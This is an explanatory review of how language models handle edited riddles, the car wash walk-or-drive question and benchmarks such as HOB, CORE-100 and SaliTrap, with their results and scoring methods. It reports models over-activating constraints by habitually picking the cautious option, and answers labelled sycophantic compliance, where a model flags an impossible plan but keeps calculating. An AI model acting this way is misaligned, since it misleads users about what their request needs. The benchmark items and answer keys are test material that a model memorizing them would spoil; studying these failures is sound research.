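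The researchers tested which riddles the models had memorized by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking them to continue it word for word. The better a model could continue a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the edited version. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a right answer on the edited version were multiplied by 0.76, which would lower an accuracy of 50% to 43%. But memorizing a riddle doesn't always lead to the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and Gemini still solved most of the edited ones.

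A few of the edited riddles are flawed. One original riddle names a railroad crossing and asks, "Can you spell that without any R's?" The answer is yes, because "that" refers to the word "that", which has no R. The edited version asks about T's instead, and the answer key gives "no" because "that" contains a T. This answer still depends on reading "that" as the word itself, although the researchers count it as literal.

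### When the asker may have misquoted the riddle

A model that gives the original answer to a slightly altered famous riddle can be seen as helpful, since a listener may fairly assume that the speaker misremembered the riddle. Fascendini and colleagues discuss a related objection, that expecting a trick is rational because questions that look like riddles usually have one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question requires a trick.

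The objection is more convincing for some questions than for others. One edited riddle describes a boat full of people, says there is more than one person on board, and asks how that is possible. Read literally, the riddle leaves nothing to explain, so a reader has good reason to suspect a mistake or a hidden catch. The same is true of Williams and Huckle's question based on the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a game show host opens a losing door and then offers the player a chance to switch. In their version, the host offers the switch without opening a door. Someone retelling the puzzle could easily leave that step out, and "switch" is the right answer to the original.

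The explanation that the model assumes the asker made a slip is much less convincing for the weights. An asker is unlikely to turn the feathers riddle into a comparison of one pound of bricks with two pounds of feathers by accident, because that means adding a number that ruins the riddle. The farmer with two chickens is even less likely to be a slip, because there is no wolf or cabbage and the boat has room for everyone. Confusing pounds with kilograms is more plausible, but ChatGPT didn't assume that Roitblat had meant equal weights. It said that a kilogram of feathers and a pound of lead weigh the same, which is false whatever he meant to ask.

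Malek and colleagues' reworded puzzles don't show whether models fail because they memorized the original riddle or because they assume the user misquoted it. Rewording removes both the memorized text and any reason to suspect a misquotation, so scores should improve under either explanation. Williams and Huckle's test with clarifying questions is more informative. They had the models ask about anything unclear, answered them, and then repeated the original question. GPT-4 Turbo still scored only 52%, but that score covers all 30 questions, not just the altered riddles, and the answers may have given useful hints as well as ruling out a misquotation.

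A model can also suggest that the user misquoted a riddle and still get the stated question wrong. In an exchange posted online by a user, GPT-4 answered that a pound of bricks weighs more than two pounds of feathers, then suggested that the user had meant to ask about a pound of each. In *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024), a model gives a better reply to the question about water, bricks, feathers and air. The reply mentions the classic riddle and a possible trick, then goes through the four stated weights and correctly chooses the three pounds of air.

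## The car wash question and the pull of a stated distance

The car wash question isn't a version of a famous riddle, so a memorized solution can't explain why models get it wrong. In February 2026, Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, wrote that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" He put the question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that the post reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments, some of which mentioned the frame problem.

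The right answer is to drive, because the car must be at the car wash. This is a presence constraint, a hidden requirement that some object be at the destination.

### Fifty-three models, ten times each

Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, soon ran a larger test, described in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Each model got Kévin's question without a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times.

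| Right answers out of 10 | Models | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS 120B |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

The share of right answers hardly changed with repetition, from 11 of 53 (21%) to 106 of 530 (20%), though Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. Repetition did show which models had been lucky the first time. Ten tries are too few to support his conclusion that the 33 models with no right answers can't reach the right one at all, because a model that is right 10% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten wrong answers in a row.

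Newer models didn't reliably do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was always right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times and GPT-5.2 never. IBM scientist Chris Hay offers another explanation in *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, saying that the failing models are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. The results for Grok-4-1 fit this, since the reasoning version was right eight times and the other version never. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro never. Opper used each provider's default settings, so some models that can reason at length may not have done so.

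### The reasons models gave for walking

The wrong answers in Opper's test gave similar reasons for walking: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. These reasons are true, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

Jo found the same reasons in a smaller experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a distance of 100 metres. Without a system prompt, the model recommended walking in all 20 trials. Jo also tried several system prompts, some of which produced more right answers. In about 70% of the 58 failures across all trials, the model treated the question as one about distance and time. In about 20%, it also considered fuel or the environment. In the remaining 10%, it mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

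Opper's test produced a few answers of this last kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, though the car would still be at home. These are unusually clear relevance failures because the model's own answer contains the deciding fact.

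Some right answers came with poor reasoning. When asked once, Perplexity's models Sonar and Sonar Pro chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. When Opper repeated the question, Sonar gave the same argument ten times but concluded each time that one should walk.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to the stated distance and calls it "salience bias". It prints wrong answers from Gemini and DeepSeek. One answer describes the question as trickier than it sounds, then recommends walking. This version of the question ends with "drive or walk", the reverse of Kévin's order, so the models weren't just choosing whichever option came first. But two answers about 50 metres can't show what effect the distance had, which could only be tested by changing it.

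### From 10 metres to 100 kilometres

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested seven open models, five from the Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They added the word "Final:" after the question, so that the answer should come next, and read off the probabilities of WALK and DRIVE. The score s is the log-odds of walking over driving, so a positive score favours walking. The models generate no text, so the same question always gets the same score. The researchers used six phrasings to see how much the wording mattered.

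In the first test, the car wash was 100 metres away. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. A score of +2.2 means a 90% probability of walking over driving, and +13.8 means odds of about a million to one. Only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, with an average of −2.4. Size didn't explain the scores, since the four Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, scored +13.8, +4.7, +12.0 and +5.9.

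The researchers then ran a distance sweep, putting 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres into the question and plotting the score at each one. As a control, they did the same with questions about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving if it is far.

The two curves can distinguish two ways of answering. A car has to be at the car wash whether the trip is 10 metres or 10 kilometres, so if the hidden constraint decided the answer, the distance would be irrelevant. The car wash curve would be flat and below zero, whatever the coffee curve looked like. If the constraint were only one consideration among several, the car wash curve would look like the coffee curve moved down by some amount δ:

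s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

In all seven models, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance, much as it did for coffee. The correlation between the car wash and coffee curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1.

| Model | Coffee at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | First tested distance at which driving to the car wash wins |
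|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

A shift of −2.0 divides the odds of walking by about 7, and one of −10.1 divides them by about 24,000. Qwen3-4B had the largest shift and still gave the wrong answer, because its initial odds of walking were so high. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* describes its two models as "completely ignoring" the need to bring the car. If the shift does come from that constraint, the description is wrong for the models in the sweep, because the constraint affected their answers, though less than the short distance did.

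The numbers don't establish that the constraint causes the shift. The car wash questions also contain the word "car", which the example coffee question does not, and that word alone could make "drive" more probable.

In another test, the researchers replaced either the distance or the purpose of the trip and measured how the score changed. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the purpose, for instance from getting the car washed to buying a coffee, had a smaller effect, and its direction varied. If the constraint were responsible for the whole shift, removing it should have moved the models consistently towards walking. Li and colleagues treat this test as only a rough guide because the result depended heavily on the replacement text, and changing 100 metres to 100 kilometres is a drastic edit.

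The shift also varies somewhat with distance. For Qwen3-8B it is −8.8 at 10 metres but averages −4.9, so the gap between its two curves must be narrower at other distances. A correlation doesn't show this because it measures whether two curves rise and fall together, not whether they are equally steep. The constraint may therefore have made some curves less steep as well as lower, though none came close to flat.

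Some of the scores would be odd if taken as advice. For example, GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to the coffee shop at every distance, including 100 kilometres. The method forces the model to answer in one word without reasoning first, so it measures the model's initial preference, not the answer a user would see after the model had reasoned through the question.

### Right because the curve starts low

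GPT-OSS-120B looks like the one model in the group that understood the question. Its scores suggest a less flattering explanation. Even for coffee 10 metres away, where nearly everyone would walk, its score is only +0.9, a 71% probability of walking. Adding the average shift gives

0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6

and a score of −1.6 means a probability of walking of 1/(1 + e^1.6), or about 17%. The measured score for the car wash at 10 metres was slightly lower, −2.1, which is 11%. Either way the model prefers to drive.

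Qwen3-32B had a slightly larger average shift, −2.9, but it started from +8.4. If GPT-OSS-120B had started there, its shift would have left it at +5.9, a 99.7% probability of walking. So GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly because it leaned little toward walking to any destination, not because the constraint had an unusually strong effect on it. Asking only the original question would not have distinguished these two explanations.

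A model could apply the constraint properly and still have a curve that falls with distance. Suppose it assigns a 15% chance to the car already being at the car wash. For that case it answers as it would about coffee, and for the other it always says to drive. GPT-OSS-120B gave walking a 71% probability for coffee at 10 metres, so its probability of walking to the car wash would be 0.15 × 71%, or about 11%, which matches the measurement. This explanation doesn't work for the other six models, though. Qwen3.5-27B gave walking a 92% probability for the car wash at 10 metres, so it would have to treat the car as almost certainly there already.

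Other tests also count against the charitable reading of GPT-OSS-120B. In Opper's test, where it wrote out its reasoning, it chose driving only once in ten tries. Opper used 50 metres and a different wording, but the score at 10 metres suggests that a shorter distance alone wouldn't have changed the answer. Perhaps writing about the short distance led the model away from its first inclination.

The researchers repeated the sweep with a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away. The curves looked similar, and across the three errands the six failing models preferred driving in only 9 of 108 questions. The tyre question is a poor one because the asker has a flat tyre, and driving on it can ruin the wheel, yet the researchers counted driving to the shop as correct. In their larger benchmark, they list driving on a flat tyre as an example of something a person can't sensibly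 do.

A stated distance or price doesn't always lead models to the wrong answer. Li and colleagues also ran one sweep in which the asker has to get a heavy purchase home, and another in which a cheap shop doesn't offer the service the asker needs. They tested six models, leaving out GPT-OSS-120B. Four preferred the workable option at every distance in the first sweep, and five at every price in the second. The curves still varied with distance or price, but the constraint shifted them far enough to keep the answer right.

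### A benchmark of 500 errands and tasks

The car wash question and the other two errands closely resemble each other, so the team built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to see how far the problem extends. It has 500 prompts about shopping, travel, work, medicine and other everyday matters. Of these, 142 are basic questions in which a hidden constraint decides the answer. The rest are variants of those questions, such as versions without the constraint, and some controls.

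Each basic question has a cue that suggests the wrong option: a short distance, a quick method, a low price, or a name that sounds right. There are five kinds of hidden constraints. Fourteen models answered every prompt ten times, and their average accuracy on the 142 questions was 84.2%.

| Hidden constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
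| Procedural | The shop is closed at that hour | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

So models usually notice an unstated condition. But presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models, and some strong models did badly on them. GPT-5.4 got 60.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.0% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1%. GPT-OSS-120B got 31.7% on presence constraints and had the lowest overall score of the 14. It was also the only one of the seven open models to prefer driving to a car wash 100 metres away.

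It isn't clear whether the presence constraint or the distance cue makes these questions hard. In HOB, presence constraints appear only with cues about distance or speed, never with a low price or a misleading name. Models were also least accurate on questions with distance cues, at 74.0% compared with 83% to 91% for the other cues. Questions that combined a presence constraint with a low price would help separate the two effects, but the researchers found no natural everyday examples.

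Nineteen of the scenarios had versions with a strong, a medium and a weak cue. In the car wash scenario, the strong version says the car wash is "literally 50 meters from my front door", the medium one puts it about ten minutes' walk away, and the weak one about two miles. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak one. This fits the sweeps, since a weaker cue leaves less for the constraint to outweigh. But models weren't necessarily more likely to notice the constraint in the weak versions. Many people would drive two miles for a coffee too, so a model can get that version right without thinking about where the car has to be.

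A language model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers. Two people regraded 300 of them and agreed with it 89.7% of the time on average. That is reliable enough to detect a gap of 20 percentage points between kinds of constraint, but not small differences between models. Most models did worse on the questions rewritten without the constraint, which suggests that some of their right answers came from a habit of choosing the cautious option. The same team built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from minimal pairs to test for this habit.

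### Whether the question is fair

According to IBM, some people on social media took the failures as proof that AI isn't very intelligent, while others blamed the question, which one user called "Stupid and unclear".

The question leaves out where the car is and whether the asker wants to use the car wash or a bucket in the driveway. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks uses a version with even less detail, mentioning only that the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away. If the car were already at the car wash, walking would be the right answer, but the asker would then need a second car for "drive" to be an option. Unless told otherwise, a listener will assume that there is one car and that it is where its owner is.

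A subtler version of the objection is that someone who plans to take the car through a car wash has no reason to ask whether to drive there. A cooperative listener may therefore suppose that the asker has some reason to consider walking, and answer the part that seems open, which is whether 50 metres is worth a drive. This resembles the objection about misquoted riddles, where a model might assume that the asker had made a mistake.

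If models answered "walk" for this reason, we would expect them to mention it, for example by saying that walking is fine if the car is already there. But nearly all the reasons that Opper and Jo recorded are about time, fuel and the environment. One condition in Jo's trials is a more direct check, because its system prompt placed the user at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway, which rules out the unusual readings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 trials. The added facts did help, since the model was never right when the system prompt gave it only a role as an expert adviser. Unclear wording may therefore explain some of the errors, but it can't explain most of them.

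A model could also ask what the user means. Hay thinks this "would get annoying really quickly", and his colleague Marina Danilevsky agrees. Opper's format didn't allow it, because the models had to pick one of two words. Danilevsky sees such challenges as tests of whether a model can tell what the user wants. She notes that people can be tricked too, and she doubts that the results show much when the user has deliberately made their intent hard to work out.

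Her criticism applies better to another viral question that IBM describes. A man told chatbots that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. The cup was upside down, so a model that took his description at face value would be misled by a false statement. Everything in Kévin's question is true, but the distance is irrelevant, as many details in real requests are.

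Opper also had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options and no further context, and 71.5% said to drive. Wunderlich had expected far more, and the figure undermines his claim that any human knows the answer instinctively. Only seven of the 53 models did better than people, each with at least eight right answers out of ten. GPT-5 got seven out of ten, about the same as people.

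The survey didn't ask for reasons, so it's hard to know why the remaining 28.5% chose walking. They may have read the question in an unusual way, answered without thinking or pressed the wrong button. Their answers show that the question is easy to get wrong at a glance, but walking is still not a good answer. People chose it much less often than the models, which picked it in 80% of their answers.

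### Later models and training on the question

The most recent systematic results are from CORE-100, for which Li and colleagues collected answers in July 2026, before that autumn's models were released. By July the strongest models rarely missed a presence constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of those questions right and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 96%, but GPT-5.4 got only 47%. The ten models chose driving 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car.

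Opper has also asked Kévin's question again, using a tool that lets many models vote. In *I want to wash my car*, a poll of 50 models, 28 of the 44 votes were for walking. A second poll with the same title, covering 35 models, had 22 votes for walking and 12 for driving. About 65% of the votes in each poll were for walking, compared with 80% of the answers in February. The polls covered different sets of models, so the drop doesn't show that any particular model improved.

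Later models may have learned this answer in training, as with the published GPT-3 failures. Danilevsky says the example no longer works because it is on Reddit and "It's been learned", though she gives no test results. The February results probably don't have this problem, because Opper published them on 19 February, four days after Kévin's post, which is hardly enough time to train and release a new model. Li and colleagues warn that training on the question may have raised the scores in their own tests.

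One sign of it would be a model that gets the original question right but fails on others with the same structure. GPT-5.4 fits that description. In another poll by Opper, it answered that the user should drive and gave the reason that the car doesn't come along if the user walks, yet it missed about 40% of the presence constraints in HOB and more than half of those in CORE-100. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini still answered that the user should walk. But GPT-5.4's poll result is a single response, and the car wash question may be easier than those about other errands.

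There is better evidence that some models found the answer by searching the web. In another Opper poll, Sonar Pro answered "drive" and cited the 71.5% figure from Rapidata's survey, adding that many AI models fail because they focus too much on the distance. In February, before the survey page existed, the same model had answered correctly four times out of ten, using an argument about calories.

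The answer can also depend on the system prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials with one short system prompt, but in none of 20 trials when the same instructions were part of a longer one. Two users can therefore get opposite answers from the same model through different apps.

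## Testing whether a right answer rests on the right fact

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may have inferred that the car has to be there. It may also just favour driving, or whichever option seems more cautious, and be right by luck. Changing the errand can separate these cases. If the user wants to buy a gift card there instead, the car can stay at home and walking makes more sense. A model that took the car into account should switch to "walk", while one with a fixed preference for driving won't.

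Many tests don't include the gift card question or anything like it. Hu, Tong and colleagues, who tested models on pairs of scientists, also built a set of 500 everyday questions with two options each. They started from a database of word associations and had GPT write scenarios in which the tempting option can't work, for instance because the errand requires a vehicle or a particular tool. Gemini answered 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The wrong answers show models choosing the tempting option, but the right answers are harder to interpret because a constraint rules out that option in every question. A model that always assumed there was such a constraint would get a perfect score.

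Asking the same question many times doesn't show whether a right answer rests on the right fact. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) gave eight models 100 brainteasers ten times each, including one about whether to walk or drive to the return lot when returning a rental car. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right. Repetition reveals which right answers were luck, but a model could say "drive" every time without relying on the fact that the car has to be at the lot.

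### Scoring both versions of a question

Li and colleagues, who ran the distance sweeps and built HOB, score the two versions together. Their method uses the rate at which a model chooses the constrained action, meaning the one that satisfies the hidden constraint, such as driving to the car wash. They call this rate pA when the constraint applies and pR when an edit has removed it. A high pR is a sign of over-activation, which means acting as if a constraint applied when it does not. Selectivity is the difference between the two rates:

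S = pA − pR

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two versions. Since the right answer without the constraint is the other action, accuracy there is 1 − pR, and

balanced accuracy = (pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always answers "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A model that always answers "walk" gets the same two scores, and so does one that picks between the two with equal probability. On the car wash question alone, these three models would score 100%, 0% and 50%.

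In the team's main test, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action every time the constraint applied (pA = 1.00), but also 18% of the time when it didn't (pR = 0.18). This gives a selectivity of about 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.91. A test with only the constrained questions would have shown 100% accuracy.

That ordinary accuracy is pA, and subtracting the balanced accuracy from it gives the overstatement:

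pA − (pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (pA + pR − 1) / 2 = (pR − (1 − pA)) / 2

pR is the error rate without the constraint and 1 − pA is the error rate with it, so ordinary accuracy is too high by half the difference between the two. For Claude Opus 4.6, the difference is 18 percentage points, so ordinary accuracy is 9 points too high. If a model missed constraints more often than it over-activated them, the difference would be negative and ordinary accuracy would be lower than the paired score.

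Balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks to the car wash can't get their car washed. A user might reasonably prefer a model that over-activates to one that misses constraints, so it helps to look at pA and pR separately as well.

### Building one hundred minimal pairs

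HOB already had versions without the constraint, and the gift card question is one of them. But most of these rewrites changed too much. The original question mentions a road trip the next day, while the gift card version mentions a friend's birthday. The two versions in a HOB pair differed in length by 10 words on average. If a model changes its answer between them, any of the differences could be the reason.

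The team therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs. In each pair, a single edit removes the constraint without changing the goal or the two options. The two versions can differ in length by at most two words and have to be at least 80% similar in their characters. Only 4 of 100 HOB pairs would have met both conditions. Changing "I want to wash my car at the car wash" to "I want to meet my sister at the car wash" would be an edit of roughly this size.

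The edit also had to reverse the answer that people give. Five raters judged each version, and at least four had to prefer the constrained action in one version and the alternative in the other. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. Two other people compared the versions side by side, and both had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 54 passed in the first round, 28 in the second and 18 in the third, which gave the team the 100 it needed. The gift card scenario failed even after a rewrite, so it isn't in the final set.

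Li and colleagues finalized their rules and analysis code on 10 July 2026, before the main test, but later logged five amendments. One lowered the minimum average rating for how natural the questions sounded from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale. Across the three rounds, raters found the versions without the constraint less natural (3.3 to 3.6) than the versions with it (4.0 to 4.2). Some over-activation could therefore occur because models treat an odd question as the more usual one.

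The questions are all in English. Claude drafted them, which could have favoured the two Claude models in the test, but they came only fourth and sixth. The test also requires models to choose between two actions. Software can easily score the answers, but this format rules out the reply many users would find most helpful, an explanation of when each action makes sense.

### Over-activation in all ten models

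Ten models answered every question seven times in July 2026, using their providers' default reasoning settings. The rates below are calculated from their accuracy on the two versions.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.922 |
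| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.898 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

Each of the ten models over-activated more often than it missed a constraint, so ordinary accuracy overstates their scores, by amounts ranging from 4 percentage points for DeepSeek R1 to 11 for GPT-5.4. The models' over-activation rates ranged from 12% to 39%, compared with 10% for the raters.

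Paired scoring also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pA but only the fourth-highest balanced accuracy. GPT-5.4 drops two places, to ninth, and DeepSeek R1 moves up three, to second. The order near the top is uncertain because the best five models are within 4 percentage points of each other, and a balanced accuracy based on 100 scenarios has a standard error of about 2 points.

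Each model's most common answer to each version helps explain the changes. GPT-5.4 usually got both versions right in 63 scenarios, chose the constrained action in both versions of 29 (over-activation), and missed the constraint in 8. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 66, 19 and 14, with one scenario unclear. The two models are about equally selective, but GPT-5.4 looks better on questions with a constraint because more of its errors are over-activations. Llama 4 Scout was the only model to get a pair exactly backwards, and it did so in one scenario.

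Some of the over-activation is very stable. The test had 400 questions, including two extra versions of each scenario that Li and colleagues used to test hints. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95% of them correctly all seven times, and it got each of the other 20 or so wrong at least three times. Random variation between answers would have spread the errors over more questions.

The human reference score of 0.867 is optimistic because the same ratings were also used to select the scenarios. A scenario stayed in the set only if at least 80% of its raters chose the constrained action in one version and at most 20% did in the other, so the raters' selectivity on it had to be at least 0.6, while selectivity for models had no minimum. The raters also saw revised versions of 40 scenarios that they had judged in an earlier round. A new group of people would probably score somewhat lower, which would make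 the best models look better by comparison.

### Where models still miss the constraint

HOB had found presence constraints to be the hardest kind, and CORE-100 shows why selectivity is low on them. The figures here are averages over the ten models:

| Hidden constraint | Scenarios | pA | pR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 16 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Capability | 22 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
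| Validity | 21 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Scope | 24 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Procedural | 17 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Over-activation is about as common for presence constraints as for the other kinds, but pA is lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.92 to 1.00 for the rest. The exact gap is uncertain because there are only 16 presence scenarios, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 17 to 33 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

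Ordinary accuracy on validity, scope and procedural constraints is so close to 100% that it hardly distinguishes one model from another. Almost all the errors there come from questions without the constraint. GPT-5.4 missed the constraint in more than half of the presence scenarios but never in the others. Its high over-activation didn't help it with errands like the car wash, so the same model can both miss constraints and over-activate them. A general preference for caution doesn't explain this pattern, because it should also have made GPT-5.4 choose driving more often in the presence scenarios.

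### When the grader is told about the constraint

Software scored CORE-100 by checking which of the two options a model had picked. Many other tests use a second language model as a judge, and researchers often tell the judge what each question is testing. With paired questions, this can lead the judge to report over-activation where there is none.

To measure the problem, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers whose correct scores they already knew. With neutral instructions, which contained only the question, the right answer and the reply to be graded, it graded all 480 correctly. They then added the scenario's description, which included the original constraint (for example, that a drive-through requires a vehicle). GPT-5.4 still correctly graded all 360 answers to versions where the constraint applied, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to versions without the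 constraint as wrong.

The judge agreed with the true score on only 25 of the 120 answers to those versions. All 95 disagreements were over correct answers, so it must also have rejected the 24 answers that were wrong. It therefore accepted just one answer, and a researcher relying on it would have put over-activation at 99% instead of the true 20%. Li and colleagues explain that the judge enforced the constraint where it didn't apply. That explains why it rejected correct answers, but not why it rejected answers that followed the constraint. Perhaps it rejected both options because one matched the action that its instructions labelled a shortcut and the other didn't match the stated right answer.

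HOB's own judge, Qwen3-32B, was less prone to this error because it was told when a question lacked the constraint. But the two people who regraded its work agreed with it only 75% and 87% of the time on those questions, compared with 89% to 97% on the others. HOB's figures for over-activation are therefore less reliable than those for missed constraints.

A similar fault may affect a result from three members of the same team. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 14 models on an earlier set of 100 HOB scenarios, again with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They report that turning on thinking made four models over-activate far more. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy without the constraint fell from 60% to 4% or less, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 76% to between 17% and 20%.

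But DeepSeek R1 always reasons at length, regardless of the thinking setting, so thinking can't explain why its accuracy fell so sharply between the two runs. In CORE-100, where software read the choices directly, DeepSeek R1 correctly answered 88% of the questions without the constraint. The paper also lists an impossible accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking. A grading or calculation error is a more plausible cause than a change in how the models reasoned, although the paper doesn't identify one.

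### Other paired tests

The earlier results without extra thinking also differ from those of CORE-100. Li, Krishnan and Padman classed seven of their 14 models as over-activating. GPT-OSS-120B had the opposite problem, with 69% of its answers right when the constraint applied and 87% right when it didn't. In CORE-100 those figures were 87% and 76%. The scenario wording and the grading method both changed between the tests, so it isn't clear which reversed the result. A label such as "over-activating" may not carry over from one set of questions to another.

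A model that misses many constraints will do better when they are removed, so this improvement does not show that it reasons well. In an earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues noted that only the two GPT-OSS models improved when HOB's constraints were removed, and called this "consistent with genuine reasoning". But GPT-OSS-120B had a pA of 0.71 and a pR of 0.13 on HOB, which gives a selectivity of 0.58, only the eighth highest of the 14 models. The difference in accuracy between the two versions of a question measures which answer a model favors, and a model that guessed at random would have a difference of zero.

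Fascendini and colleagues' riddles provide an independent check, with people who had no part in choosing the questions. Here the equivalent of over-activation is looking for a trick in a riddle that was edited to remove it. Models used a trick or an unusual reading in 83% of answers to the original riddles and 50% of answers to the edited ones, a difference of 0.33. For people, the rates were 63% and 12%, a difference of 0.52. Yet overall accuracy was almost the same, at 68% for models and 66% for people, because people often recognized that a riddle needed a trick but didn't find it. Accuracy averaged over both versions would not have shown that the two groups made opposite errors.

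A selective model responds to the edit but may not treat the constraint as decisive. In the distance sweeps, Qwen3-32B preferred walking to both the car wash and the coffee shop at 100 metres. At 3 kilometres, it preferred driving to the car wash but still preferred walking to the coffee shop. Whether a model looks selective can therefore depend on the distance in the question. CORE-100 can't detect this because it doesn't vary the strength of the misleading cue within a pair.

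## Whether models hold the missing knowledge and can be prompted to use it

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may not know that a car has to be there to be washed, or it may know this and fail to use it. If it knows, a short reminder in the prompt might be enough to correct the answer. Wu and colleagues tried to find out whether such knowledge is missing or unused with a test called SaliTrap, which they present in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*

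### Impossible plans among the numbers

SaliTrap has 1,145 requests for help with a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request hides the problem among prices, distances and times, and contains six numbers on average. In one request, a worker has to carry 300 kg of sand across a building site in an open funnel, at most 8 kg at a time, for 8 yuan a trip. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and a cost of 304 yuan, but the sand would run out through the bottom of the funnel.

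There are four types of trap:

- Missing prerequisite (195 requests): a tool lacks a property that the job needs, like the funnel.
- Environmental mismatch (164): the surroundings stop a tool from working, as when someone tries to light a lighter 50 metres under water.
- Temporal or physiological violation (301): the plan requires time to run backwards or the body to do something it can't. One student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise a mark that came out the day before yesterday.
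- Rule mismatch (485): someone offers a substitute that an institution won't accept, such as amusement park tokens at a supermarket checkout.

A language model reads each answer and gives it one of five labels. A "strict pass" identifies the problem immediately and leaves out the pointless calculation. "Sycophantic compliance" means the answer points out the problem early but continues planning or calculating anyway. "CoT hijacked" (CoT stands for chain of thought) means the answer gets caught up in the numbers and raises the problem only later. A "hard fail" never raises it, and a "refusal" declines the request without showing any understanding of why.

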